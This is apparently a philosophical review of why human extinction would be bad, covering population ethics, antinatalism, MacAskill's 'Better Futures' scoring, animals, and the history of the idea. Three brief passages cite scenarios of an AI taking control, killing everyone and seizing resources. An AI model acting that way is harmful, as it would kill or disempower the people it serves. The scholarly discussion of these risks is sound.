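The date therefore matters more for some sacrifices than for others. If a soldier died so that his grandchildren could live in peace, and they did, extinction next year would not make his sacrifice pointless, but it would make pointless the sacrifice of a scientist who gave up her career to protect people ten thousand years from now. People are also likely to keep making sacrifices for the future as long as they expect to have one, so whenever the end comes, the most recent sacrifices will have been in vain. That loss occurs in every history, like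 the misfortune in Lenman's argument, but a longer history also contains many more sacrifices that achieved their purpose.

### The value of humanity itself

Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art and natural wonders are. On his view, we must be disposed to ensure the survival of something with this kind of value in order to respond to it properly. A museum can have good reason to protect a fresco this year even though the fresco will eventually crumble. Similarly, Frick's view gives people a reason to prevent extinction now and a further reason to prevent it later.

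It is less clear how much better a billion years would be than a million, because Frick's view does not specify whether a valuable thing that lasts twice as long is twice as good. Handfield discusses a related idea from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought that we have reason to preserve particular valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. Handfield points out that this reason applies to an object however long it has existed and however long it will last. He expects the reason's strength to stay roughly constant over time, so that terrible conditions in the distant future could eventually outweigh it.

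A more specific proposal is that extinction would be bad because it would end rational activity. In *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, Clifton considers this as an alternative to the utilitarian view, on which postponing extinction matters if it maximizes total happiness. Critics of the utilitarian view often object that we have reason to make people happy but not to create happy people. They also object that the view can't explain why losing a utopia would be terrible but losing a large dystopia would not, since the dystopia could contain more happiness overall.

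Clifton regretfully concludes that rational activity faces similar objections that are even harder to answer. For example, having reason to make existing people rational doesn't imply that we have reason to create new rational people. If rational activity did make the world better wherever it occurred, the date of extinction would matter a great deal, since every additional generation would add more of it. But someone who doubts that additional happiness gives us a reason to create people is unlikely to accept that additional rational activity does.

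### Work left undone

In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) develops the idea that extinction soon would be bad because humans have started things they haven't completed. For most of the species' history, people lived in small groups of hunter-gatherers. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and modern science is only a few centuries old. According to Knutzen, people who learned that extinction was near might protest that the story can't be over yet, rather than think of all the happiness that would be lost.

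Knutzen distinguishes two kinds of value. Something has perpetuation-value if it is worth continuing, and progress-value if it is worth completing or bringing closer to completion. Art has no point of completion, so it may be worth continuing but can't be worth completing. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, and people can get nearer to that goal even if they never reach it. He compares science to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes. The early runners won't see the finish, but they share in the achievement if their team gets there.

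Justice plays a smaller part in his account than one might expect. Feeding the hungry may be more urgent than sending another probe into space, but he thinks the need to feed people is a reason to feed them if humanity continues, not a reason for humanity to continue. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason for humanity to continue.

Progress-value has a limit. If science needs another 10,000 years to get as far as it can, extinction in 100 years would leave it unfinished, but extinction in a million or a billion years would not. Knutzen accepts that, on this view, nothing would be bad about extinction if humanity had completed all of its important projects. He does not consider this a serious problem, because there may be other reasons to want humanity to survive.

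A longer history can even be worse by this standard. Knutzen compares a long future with little cultural progress and a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full potential. If the average person is equally well off in both, the long future has more total wellbeing, but he considers the shorter one more meaningful.

One objection is that meaning of this kind might not matter if it doesn't make anyone's life better. Knutzen raises it himself. He imagines people passing a light from one to another until they form a beautiful pattern that only an observer in space could appreciate. If there is no such observer and the people get nothing out of it, the exercise is pointless. He answers that science is different because people can understand its goal, take part in it and care about it. But these facts could also explain why science makes lives better, in which case its value would be a kind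 of wellbeing after all. In his best case, future people discover a unified theory of physics and are no better off as a result. He still finds this discovery meaningful, but he gives readers who disagree little reason to change their minds.

### Weighing these reasons against how people live

Few people who hold these views think humanity should continue in all circumstances. Frick wants it to survive in a flourishing state, and Kaczmarek and Beard require future lives to be worth living. Fanciullo argues that such conditions are a problem for any view that humanity's existence has value beyond the wellbeing of the people in it.

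He compares extinction with two futures, one in which every life is barely worth living and one in which every life is barely not worth living. He assumes that the first would be better than extinction and the second worse. He then turns one into the other by changing a single life at a time.

Suppose each good life counts for +1, each bad life for −1, and extinction for 0. A future with 500 good lives and 500 bad ones then has a total wellbeing of 0. If one good life becomes bad, the total falls to −2. A supporter of additional value who says this future would be worse than extinction must accept that humanity's additional value is less than 2. That is less than the difference one barely good life makes, which is very little for something supposed to be so important.

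Suppose instead that the additional value is 100. The future is then better than extinction until there are 450 good lives and 550 bad ones, at which point the future and extinction are equally good. Fanciullo thinks any choice of value, whether 50, 100 or 400, would be arbitrary.

Supporters could say that extinction and a future with slightly more bad lives than good ones are not precisely comparable, so that such a future might be neither better nor worse than extinction. Similarly, perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, yet they were not exactly equal, since one more paper by Einstein would not have put him ahead. Fanciullo replies that there must still be a point at which the future becomes definitely worse than extinction, and that supporters can't say where it is.

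This shows that they need to explain how much weight humanity's additional value has, but it doesn't show that the value is zero. People often weigh different values against each other without knowing exactly how they compare. A town might accept a short traffic delay to save an ancient oak but refuse a very long one. Nobody can say exactly how long a delay would be too long, but few would conclude that the tree is worthless.

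If Fanciullo is right, though, the importance of the date depends entirely on how many people would live between an early extinction and a late one, and how good their lives would be. His objection matters less if most of those people would have good lives, because supporters of additional value would then agree with him that early extinction would be a loss.

### What imagined cases can settle

Imagined cases can separate things that normally go together. A population that lasts longer usually contains more people, so Handfield has to invent his two species to ask about length alone. Imagined cases can also refute general claims. For example, a single future in which everyone is miserable is enough to show that a longer history is not always better.

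They are less reliable as evidence of what people care about. Scheffler predicts that the infertility scenario would distress people, but psychologists would need to study whether it would, and how many people it would distress. Knutzen says something similar about his own view and calls for research on how widely people care about humanity's collective achievements.

It can also be hard to tell which part of a case people are reacting to. Scheffler chose the infertility scenario partly because nobody in it dies early. But the last people would grow old without anyone younger to look after them, so a reader who finds the scenario dreadful may be reacting to the process of going extinct rather than to the loss of everything that would have come later.

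A billion years is a thousand times longer than a million, but most of us picture both as an extremely long time. If human survival for either period seems about equally good, that may only be because we can't imagine the difference.

Finally, the cases often assume knowledge that nobody has. Fanciullo asks us to suppose that the miserable lives have no chance of ever improving. Extinction can look like the better choice under that assumption, but people deciding whether to prevent an actual catastrophe would have to allow that their descendants might find a way to live well.

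## How theories of value score a future with no people

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He claims that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, a claim that psychologists have since tested. Parfit thinks the difference between 99% and 100% is very much greater, because almost all of civilization's history may still lie ahead, and if that whole possible history lasted a day, the part so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

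Suppose that 8 billion people are alive, and that a trillion more will live later if anyone survives the war. For simplicity, assume each death in the war removes as much wellbeing as one later life would contain.

| | People killed | Later lives lost | Loss on the total view | Loss on a person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% killed | 7.92 billion | 0 | 7.92 billion lives | 7.92 billion lives |
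| 100% killed | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 1,008 billion lives | 8 billion lives |

On the total view, a war that kills everyone loses about a trillion more lives than a war that kills 99% of people, which is 126 times the difference between the 99% war and peace. On a person-affecting view, it loses only 80 million more, a ninety-ninth of that difference. Both theories count the deaths in the war the same way, but only the total view also counts the trillion people who would have lived later.

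The factor of 126 depends on the assumed trillion later lives. Rendall quotes an estimate that killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than killing 99%, which would require about 8 quadrillion later lives. Alexandrie and Maya Eden point out that the argument from lost generations depends on an assumption about future population. If every generation were a quarter smaller than the one before, only 24 billion people would live after the present 8 billion, and only 240 million after a war that left 80 million survivors. Killing 99% would then eliminate about 32 billion present and future lives, and killing the remaining 1% would eliminate about 320 million more. So even on the total view, Parfit's judgment holds only if the survivors would recover and their descendants would last.

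The losses in the table are all relative to peace. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, recommends this kind of comparison, in which we imagine that the cause of extinction never happened. Someone could object that a war capable of killing everyone would otherwise have killed nearly everyone, so extinction should be compared with the survival of a ruined remnant of humanity. Mogensen answers with a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A young woman steps off the kerb and a bus kills her. Had the bus hit her a little less hard, she would have died of her injuries some weeks later, but nobody concludes that she lost only those weeks. McMahan's solution is to imagine that the accident never happened.

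Parfit expected support for his view both from utilitarians, who would mourn the lost happiness, and from people who care more about future achievements in science, the arts and justice. Mogensen doubts that an ideal of excellence always favours a longer history, because it may be better to average achievements than to add them up. He suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career as a director would arguably have been a greater achievement if it had ended in 1980, after *The Godfather* and *Apocalypse Now*. If our descendants fell below the standard of earlier generations, a history judged by its average would get worse as it went on.

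### Adding up, averaging and setting a threshold

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's wellbeing:

V = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N,

where u₁ is the wellbeing in the first person's whole life and N is the number of people. A future without people adds nothing to the sum. Extinction is therefore exactly as bad as the lost future would have been good, and it would be a gain if that future contained more misery than happiness.

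Many philosophers distrust the total view because of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. On the total view, a population of 2 trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each is better than a population of 10 billion with 100 each, because its total wellbeing is 2 trillion rather than 1 trillion. Yet every life in the larger population is barely worth living. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, cite formal proofs that nobody can avoid this conclusion without rejecting some other principle. A supporter of the total view can put wellbeing on two scales, one for higher goods such as understanding and one for simple pleasures, and always rank the higher goods first. No number of lives with only simple pleasures would then outweigh a population with higher goods.

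The repugnant conclusion, the claim that enough mediocre lives would be better than billions of excellent ones, matters less for extinction than its fame suggests. A person can reject it and still believe that a trillion excellent lives are far better than none.

On the average view, the value of an outcome is total wellbeing divided by the number of people who ever live. Suppose human lives so far have averaged 5, on a scale where any life above 0 is worth living. Extinction would keep the average at 5. It would therefore be worse than a future in which everyone's life is at 7, but better than one in which everyone's life is at 4, even though everyone in that future would be glad to be alive.

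The average view has other implications that are hard to accept. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, gives the example of a world with only one person, whose wellbeing is slightly above the average in our world of 8 billion. The average view ranks that world above ours, but almost everyone would prefer ours. Parfit imagined a hell in which tyrants torture nearly everyone and will torture any new children slightly less. On the average view, it would be better to have the children because they would raise average wellbeing.

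A compromise known as variable value theory multiplies average wellbeing by a number that grows with the population but eventually levels off. This handles the case of the single happy person, because extra people matter a great deal when there are few. It doesn't help with Parfit's hell, where the population is already large. An experiment by Mogensen and colleagues gives averaging only weak support, because people's judgments changed with the wording. People who compared concrete populations tended to approve of adding miserable lives if that raised the average. But when the researchers put the question in the abstract, the same idea got a mean rating of 3.31 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good), slightly below neutral.

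On critical-level views, a life makes the world better only if its wellbeing exceeds some level c:

V = (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (u_N − c).

Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount, c, from each person's wellbeing before adding up the results. If c is 0, this is the total view. If c is 5, a trillion people with a wellbeing of 4 contribute −1 each, for a total of −1 trillion, so an empty future, which scores 0, is better than theirs. Critics find this hard to believe, since each of those people has a life worth living. Lowering c reduces the problem but moves the theory closer to the repugnant conclusion.

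Supporters reply that a positive critical level is justified because it gives weight to long, unified lives. If the critical level c is 2, one life with a wellbeing of 10 counts for 8, while two half-length lives with a wellbeing of 5 each count for only 6 in total. John Broome, one of the philosophers who developed this approach, thinks there is such a level but does not claim to know what it is. So he is inclined to think, but does not claim to know, that early extinction would make the world worse.

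### Views on which extra happy people add nothing

Jan Narveson gave the best-known statement of the person-affecting idea, that we should want to make people happy but can be neutral about making happy people. Most who agree with him add that creating a miserable person is bad. Philosophers call the combination of these views the procreation asymmetry.

The asymmetry seems to favour extinction. Among a trillion future people, some would surely be miserable. If their misery counts against creating them, but the happiness of everyone else does not count in favour of creating anyone, an empty future ranks higher. The philosopher Nils Holtug, among others, has raised this as an objection to the asymmetry.

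Mogensen replies that the objection depends on a bad thing and a neutral thing always adding up to a bad thing. People who accept the asymmetry have separate reasons to deny this, which he illustrates with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok. The numbers are each person's lifetime wellbeing.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B is not worse than A, because it only adds a life worth living. C is better than B, because the same two people exist and they have more wellbeing, equally shared. So C is not worse than A. If it were, B, which is worse than C, would also be worse than A. Yet C differs from A only in a loss for Afryea, which is bad, and in the existence of Beom-seok, which is supposed to be neutral. The supposedly neutral addition has offset the loss. In the same way, many happy lives could offset the misery of a few, and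 extinction would not be better after all.

Adding neutral lives can also cancel out something good, which is a problem for people who want humanity to continue. Suppose Beom-seok's birth would raise Afryea's wellbeing from 5 to 6 and give him a life at 1. This seems good for both of them. But an outcome in which both have 5 would be better still, and on the asymmetry that outcome is no better than Afryea living alone at 5. So the outcome with 6 and 1 can't be better than Afryea living alone either. Frick combines the asymmetry with his view that humanity has final value. If Mogensen is right, trillions of neutral lives might cancel that value too, and Frick could say only that extinction is neither better nor worse than survival.

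A deeper problem for person-affecting views is that our choices affect who will exist. Parfit imagined two medical programmes. One would treat pregnant women for a disease that would otherwise disable their children. The other would find women with a temporary condition that would disable any child they conceived now, and advise them to wait two months so that they have different, healthy children instead. Cancelling the first programme would be worse for the children who would have been treated, but cancelling the second would be worse for nobody, since the children born with the disability would otherwise never have existed. Parfit thought the programmes equally worthwhile if they produced the same results, and many people agree.

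A supporter of Narveson's idea can accept this and still reject the total view. She can hold that when the same number of people will live either way, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse, even if the two outcomes contain different people. This principle covers the medical programmes but not extinction, which changes how many people live. So the medical programmes show that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular, but not that it is better for more people to live.

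### What people could complain about

Contractualists judge acts by what people can justify to one another, so an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would keep millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause pain or early death, and traumatize the people who lived through it. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, because those happen to somebody and people who never exist have no complaint.

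If an otherwise harmless gas left everyone infertile and also removed any sorrow about it, a contractualist would struggle to identify a victim, but many people would still think something terrible had happened. Contractualists can reply that their theory is about what people owe each other, and that some events are regrettable even though they wrong nobody. That defence is reasonable, but it leaves the value of an empty future for another theory to determine. Under contractualism, it is still wrong to recklessly endanger people now alive, whatever the theory implies about their unborn descendants.

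### Theories that favour an empty world

Benatar's case for extinction also begins with an asymmetry, this one between pain and pleasure within a single life. Benatar holds that pain is bad and pleasure is good. The absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. Since every life contains some pain, Benatar concludes that never coming into existence is always better.

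Mogensen finds the same mistake here as in the argument from procreation. He imagines Csaba, who might live for two periods:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Never exists | – | – |
| Mild life | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed life | 5 | −1 |

Benatar accepts that a life with no pain, like the mild one, would be no worse for Csaba than never existing. The mixed life seems better for him than the mild one, because a great deal of happiness makes up for a little pain. If so, the mixed life can't be worse for him than never existing. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would apparently have to deny that it is ever worth going through some pain for greater happiness at another time. Denying that would also count against visiting the dentist.

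Benatar also argues that people overrate how well their lives are going. In one international survey that Mogensen cites, 83.6% of respondents described themselves as very happy or quite happy. Benatar considers such reports far too optimistic. If he could show that most lives contain more bad than good, the total view would also favour extinction, and he would not need his asymmetry. To show this, he would need much stronger evidence than the fact that people sometimes misjudge their own happiness.

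Under negative utilitarianism, one outcome is worse than another if and only if it contains more suffering. An outcome with no suffering is therefore the best possible, and happiness can never make up for pain. Karl Popper suggested something like this, though he later rejected that reading. J. J. C. Smart objected in 1958 by imagining a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Since everyone would suffer at least a little if they kept living, negative utilitarianism seems to imply that using the weapon would make the world better.

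Mogensen observes that Smart's argument leaves out animals. Killing only humans would end human suffering but not necessarily reduce suffering overall. The theory clearly favours only the extinction of everything that can suffer, which most people would find no easier to accept. Its supporters can reply, as Knutsson does, that people may argue for having no more children but should not advocate or engage in violence. This answers the charge that the view recommends murder, but not Smart's complaint about value, that a painless end to everyone would count as good news.

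Few philosophers today are negative utilitarians, but many give suffering extra weight while still counting happiness. Suppose each unit of suffering counts twice as much as a unit of happiness. A future with 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering then scores 20 rather than 60. Extinction would still be a loss, but a much smaller one. With 51 units of suffering, it would be a gain.

### Whether existing can be better for someone than never existing

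Many of these arguments seem to depend on whether a person can gain by being created. Broome argues that she can't. If it were better for her to exist than never to exist, it would have been worse for her never to exist. But if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom anything could have been worse.

Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz argue that even if existing is better for a person than never existing, it doesn't follow that never existing would have been worse for her. They imagine a guardian angel who wants only what is best for her. If the angel should prefer that she exist, then existing is better for her. But this comparison holds only if she exists, because it needs a person for whom one outcome is better or worse, so if she never exists, nothing is worse for her.

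Extinction harms none of the people who would have lived later on either Broome's view or Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's, so the dispute has less bearing on extinction than one might expect. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's view has this result because those people will not exist to be worse off.

We can rank outcomes without settling whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. If Broome is right, it is not worse for a child to live for a year in constant agony than never to exist, because there is no such comparison. Almost everyone would still agree that the year of agony makes the world worse, presumably because the child's life is bad for the child, which we can see without comparing it with anything. A person who accepts this can also say that a happy life is good for the person who lives it, and that a world with such lives is better than a world without them. Parfit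 concluded that we need principles of this kind, which concern the quality and number of lives but not whether an outcome is better or worse for particular people. Supporters of the procreation asymmetry can agree about the child and reject the claims about happy lives, but they then have to explain why only bad lives count.

### When the zero point matters

Most of these theories give an empty future a score of 0. It is easy to read too much into that number. Suppose someone scores four futures, then adds 30 to every score:

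| | Original score | After adding 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Miserable future | −20 | 10 |
| Empty future | 0 | 30 |
| Good future | 40 | 70 |
| Best future | 100 | 130 |

As before, moving the zero point doesn't change the ranking of the futures or the differences between their scores. The miserable future's score is now positive instead of negative, but it is still 20 points lower than the empty future's.

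Adding 30 to every score changes the fractions, raising the good future from 40% to 54% of the best one's value. A claim such as "this future achieves 40% of what is possible" therefore means nothing until we know which future scores 0.

We can avoid the problem by saying where we measure from. The good future is 40 of the 100 points from the empty future to the best one, both before and after the change. A person with these scores who wants the highest expected value would therefore be indifferent between the good future for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best future and a 60% chance of extinction.

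Adding the same number to every life's wellbeing can change how the total view ranks populations. Ten people with a wellbeing of 5 each total 50, and twenty people with 2 each total 40, so the smaller population ranks higher. If we add 3 to everyone's wellbeing, the larger population ranks higher, by 100 to 80, while an empty world stays at 0. The score of the empty future as a whole is only a choice of scale, but the point at which a life becomes worth living is therefore a question about value, and the answer can decide whether extinction is better or worse than survival.

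### Survival and flourishing in "Better Futures"

The "Better Futures" essays, from a research organization called Forethought, show how much can rest on such a scale. In MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the question is whether to make human survival more likely or to make the future better if humans do survive. He gives extinction a value of roughly 0 and the best future we could feasibly reach a value of 1. As an illustration, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century and that the future would then be worth 0.1 on average. The expected value of the future is

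0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

Suppose extinction scores 0, the best possible future scores 1, and the average future in which humanity survives scores 0.1. With an 80% chance of survival, the expected value of the future is 0.08. Removing all risk to survival would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising the average surviving future from 0.1 to 0.125 would achieve as much as eliminating the risk.

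The factor of 36 depends on the judgment that the gap in value between extinction and the expected future is only a ninth of the gap between the expected future and the best one. It does not depend on calling extinction 0. If we add 0.3 to every outcome, removing the risk still gains 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.02, and perfecting the future still gains 0.8 × (1.3 − 0.4) = 0.72. But if someone put extinction at −0.5 on the original scale and left the other two values unchanged, removing the risk would gain 0.12, and perfecting the future would be only six times as valuable.

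In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend the low score for the expected future. They define these values through gambles, and argue that we should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to the guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. For example, a society of a hundred billion people who are free, happy and at peace could still fall far short of the best future if value grows with scale, since flourishing across a galaxy might be worth billions of times as much as flourishing in one solar system. A reader who would never take the gamble can treat that refusal as evidence that the society is worth more than 60% of the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat it as a sign that we don't appreciate how good the best future would be. Assigning scores can't settle this disagreement, because the scores are defined by which gambles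 we should prefer.

A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against thinking of a future as barren because it scores a low percentage, since the joy and freedom in it would be entirely real. Even a future that scores near 0 can contain people. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an AI that takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps some humans alive, much as humans conserve giant pandas.

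MacAskill's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2026), a supplement to the essays, adds that a world that needs saving from catastrophe is probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 0.19, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 0.01. If we learn that we just prevented a catastrophe, the chance that our world is badly run rises from 50% to 95%. The future we saved is then worth only 0.019 on average, about a fifth of our earlier estimate. This is a good reason to consider which worlds a safeguard would save, though the size of the effect depends on invented numbers.

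Extinction still matters a great deal on this account. MacAskill concludes that improving the future deserves roughly the same priority as surviving, and he is unsure how much anyone can do to improve it. He also calculates that, by the US government's standard of about $10 million per life saved, Americans alone should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. That figure includes nothing for future generations, so a person-affecting theorist could accept it. She would find the factor of 36 much less relevant, because it depends mostly on how well things go for people who don't exist yet.

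### What a world without humans would contain

MacAskill scores the extinction of all life that began on Earth as 0. If humans alone died out, forests, oceans and billions of animals would remain. Mogensen notes that an engineered pandemic would probably spare species only distantly related to us.

Counting animals can change the size of the loss from human extinction, or even turn it into a gain. Suppose human lives would be worth 100 and the lives of farmed animals −30, and that wildlife would triple if humans disappeared because it would regain its habitats.

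| | Value with humans | Value without humans | Loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals' lives are good on balance | 100 − 30 + 10 = 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Wild animals' lives are bad on balance | 100 − 30 − 10 = 60 | −30 | 90 |

If wild lives are good and farmed animals suffer three times as much as we assumed, the world with humans is worth only 20, and extinction would be an improvement.

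Nobody knows the true number of wild animals, but according to figures that Mogensen cites, the abundance of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28% over forty years, and that of marine vertebrates by 22%. So human extinction could well increase the number of wild animals, but it is much harder to say whether that would be good. Many species produce vast numbers of offspring that die almost at once, and some writers conclude that suffering predominates in nature, while others think this conclusion goes well beyond the evidence.

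There is a similar dispute about chickens raised for meat, of which the United States produced nearly 9 billion in 2007. Many people believe these birds have lives not worth living. The economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk disagree, partly because the birds have plenty of food and only about 5% die before slaughter.

A technological civilization may be the only thing that could protect other species from the brightening Sun. A person who values wild animals' lives might therefore see human extinction as good for the next million years but bad after that.

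On a critical-level view with one welfare threshold for all species, most wild animals probably fall below it, so their lives make the world worse even if they are happy. Human extinction would then be bad partly because it would let wildlife recover. Most people would regard this as a reason to doubt the theory.

Some people also value nature apart from any creature's experience. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth, who spends his final days destroying every living thing he can, painlessly if necessary. Many people think he does wrong, even though he harms no other human. If they are right, a world without humans can contain something of value, and extinction is less bad than the human losses alone would suggest. But the last man also kills animals that might have gone on to enjoy their lives, so a better test would have him destroy only plants, in a world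 with no animals left. Some people would still object to that, though probably fewer.

A later intelligent species could replace some of the value lost through human extinction. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that some other animal would eventually develop a civilization if humans alone died out. Suppose the chance is 60% and such a civilization would be as good as ours. If the human future is worth 100, an Earth without humans is then worth 60 in expectation, and the expected loss from extinction is 40 instead of 100. On a person-affecting view, this possibility doesn't make extinction less bad, because a later civilization would not benefit the 8 billion people who would die. The 60% is also little better than a guess, since only one species in Earth's history has built a civilization.

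The cause of extinction also matters. After a pandemic, apes, crows and octopuses might have hundreds of millions of years to evolve, but an AI that killed everyone and then took over the planet's land and energy might leave no species alive to evolve.

A future without humans might still contain aliens. MacAskill thinks there is perhaps a roughly even chance that they would eventually settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If they used half the resources that humans would have used, and used them equally well, the loss from extinction would be half as large as if those resources went unused. His estimate may be too high, because the observable universe may contain around 10²⁰ Earth-like planets and astronomers have found no sign of life on any of them.

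MacAskill also changes his zero point when he accounts for aliens. Suppose an AI without feelings kills everyone and spreads through space making something worthless, such as paperclips. If the rest of the universe is empty, this is no worse than the extinction of all life on Earth, and both can score 0. But if aliens would otherwise have put the resources it uses to good use, the AI has destroyed something of great value and should score far below 0. MacAskill prefers to keep the AI's takeover at 0 and measure everything else from there. This is harmless as long as readers remember it, but one who forgot might assume that nothing had been lost, when the aliens would have lost a large part of their future.

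## How a world without humans came to seem normal

For most of Western history, hardly anyone believed that a permanent future without humans was possible, so few could have regarded it as normal. *Human Extinction* (Torres, 2024) traces the idea from the earliest Greek philosophers to present-day research on existential risk. *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) gives a timeline from prehistory to the Covid-19 pandemic. Both rely mainly on Western writers, so we learn little from them about what people believed elsewhere.

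### Why people expected humans to return

Ancient writers did describe disasters that killed everyone. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes knew that people had found fossils of sea creatures on dry islands such as Malta. According to Torres's Salon article *We’re all gonna die!* (2023), he concluded that Earth alternates between wet and dry phases, and that each wet phase drowns all humans. But he thought humans reappear every time the land dries out. The Roman poet Lucretius also wrote of humankind perishing, but believed that every loss is eventually made good.

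Moynihan traces this confidence to the principle of plenitude, the belief that every real possibility comes about sooner or later. Humans exist, so they are clearly possible, and if they never returned after vanishing, a real possibility would remain unfulfilled, which the principle rules out. In the FUTURES Podcast episode *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, he gives the example of a plant that the Romans used as a contraceptive until the supply ran out. Roman naturalists recorded its disappearance but assumed that anything lost in one place or time would turn up in another. The dodo died out in the 1600s, but people took about 200 years to realize that it was gone for good.

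Torres puts more weight on Christianity. If every person is immortal, as Christians believed, then humanity can't die out. They also believed that God's plan required people to be there for the final judgment, when he would reward the good and punish the wicked. They expected humans to live on in heaven or hell after the world ended.

Some people could conceive of a world without humans even when they had no reason to expect one. Moynihan acknowledges that medieval theologians such as William of Ockham described a possible world without human minds, though they believed that God would never create it.

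Evidence that species had died out did not immediately lead people to imagine a world permanently without humans. In the late seventeenth century, the English scientist Robert Hooke argued that earthquakes had wiped out some species, and Edmond Halley suggested that a comet could destroy every living thing. Both assumed that people would repopulate the Earth afterwards. As late as the 1830s, the geologist Charles Lyell thought that the iguanodon, a dinosaur, might one day reappear in the woods. An educated person in 1700 could therefore be as calm about the end of humanity as someone today who thinks that humans will be gone whatever happens, because she expected them to come back.

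### Fossils, heat death and the hydrogen bomb

By 1800, the French naturalist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species from their fossils. Around the same time, geologists came to accept that Earth was very old and that humans had been absent for most of its past. A few writers also considered that humans could disappear in the future. Baron d'Holbach wrote in the 1770s that if Earth were destroyed, humanity would disappear with it forever. In Mary Shelley's 1826 novel *The Last Man*, a pandemic kills off humanity while plants and animals live on. Moynihan considers it the first proper portrayal of humanity ending without the world ending too.

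Cuvier thought that violent catastrophes had killed off the extinct species he studied. Darwin explained extinction as the result of small, ordinary changes over very long periods. Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, argues that Darwin thereby made extinction mundane. This is close to one step in the four-step reasoning, that a future without humans is the normal course of things. Yet many of Darwin's British readers still thought extinction mattered, reasoning that if it came about slowly and regularly, people might foresee and prevent it.

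Harper adds that many of the people who wanted to prevent human extinction were eugenicists, who hoped to save the species by controlling who had children. The physician Caleb Saleeby declared in 1909 that "eugenics is going to save the world". Harper criticizes Moynihan's book on the subject for never using the word "eugenics" in 424 pages. This is a fair correction to any account in which people simply became wiser as they learned about extinction. But it doesn't show that the eugenicists were wrong to fear extinction, since people can propose cruel remedies for real dangers.

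In the 1850s, physicists worked out the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that the universe will eventually run out of usable energy. The law gave people their first scientific reason to believe that humans would certainly die out. Scientists first expected the end within tens of millions of years, but now put it trillions of years away. The philosopher Bertrand Russell lamented that all human genius was "destined to extinction in the vast death of the solar system".

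Nuclear weapons brought the possible date of human extinction much closer. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo exploded with two and a half times the expected force and scattered radioactive particles as far as Europe and Australia. A war with many such bombs might poison the whole planet. That December, Bertrand Russell warned about eight million radio listeners that such a war would bring "universal death".

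Most scientists of the time still thought that natural disasters were always local. That changed after 1980, when a team that included Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. About ten years later, a graduate student identified the crater in Mexico. So scientists began to take extinction from natural causes seriously as a near-term danger only after decades of worrying about nuclear war, even though natural extinction can seem like the older and more familiar idea.

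### Where the two histories differ

Moynihan dates the idea of human extinction to the eighteenth century, and Torres dates the idea of permanent extinction to the nineteenth. The dates differ partly because Moynihan looks for the first people who formed the idea, while Torres looks for the time when many people accepted it and had a credible cause in mind. Torres's date is more relevant here, because an idea has to spread before it can seem normal.

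Torres and Moynihan also disagree about which discoveries and events mattered most. Torres thinks it is hard to overstate the shock of learning that the universe would run down, while Moynihan thinks the end seemed too far off to be pressing. Moynihan sees the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 as a turning point. Torres argues instead that people at first saw atomic bombs as a threat to civilization rather than to the species, and that the fear of extinction took hold only after Castle Bravo.

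Moynihan calls the discovery of extinction perhaps one of humanity's crowning achievements, because people can take responsibility for their future only once they know they could lose it. Torres describes the same history as a series of traumas. In both accounts, most people who came to believe that extinction would be permanent were disturbed by it. Moynihan names an early exception, the Marquis de Sade, who advocated voluntary human extinction in the 1790s. The more peaceful picture of a world without humans owes much more to environmental writing of the past forty years than to Sade.

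### An Earth that recovers

In the 1980s, the deep ecology movement held that all parts of nature are equally valuable, at least in principle. Its members mostly wanted people to live more simply. In 1991, the American activist Les Knight founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out". It went further and asked people to stop having children so that the rest of the living world could recover.

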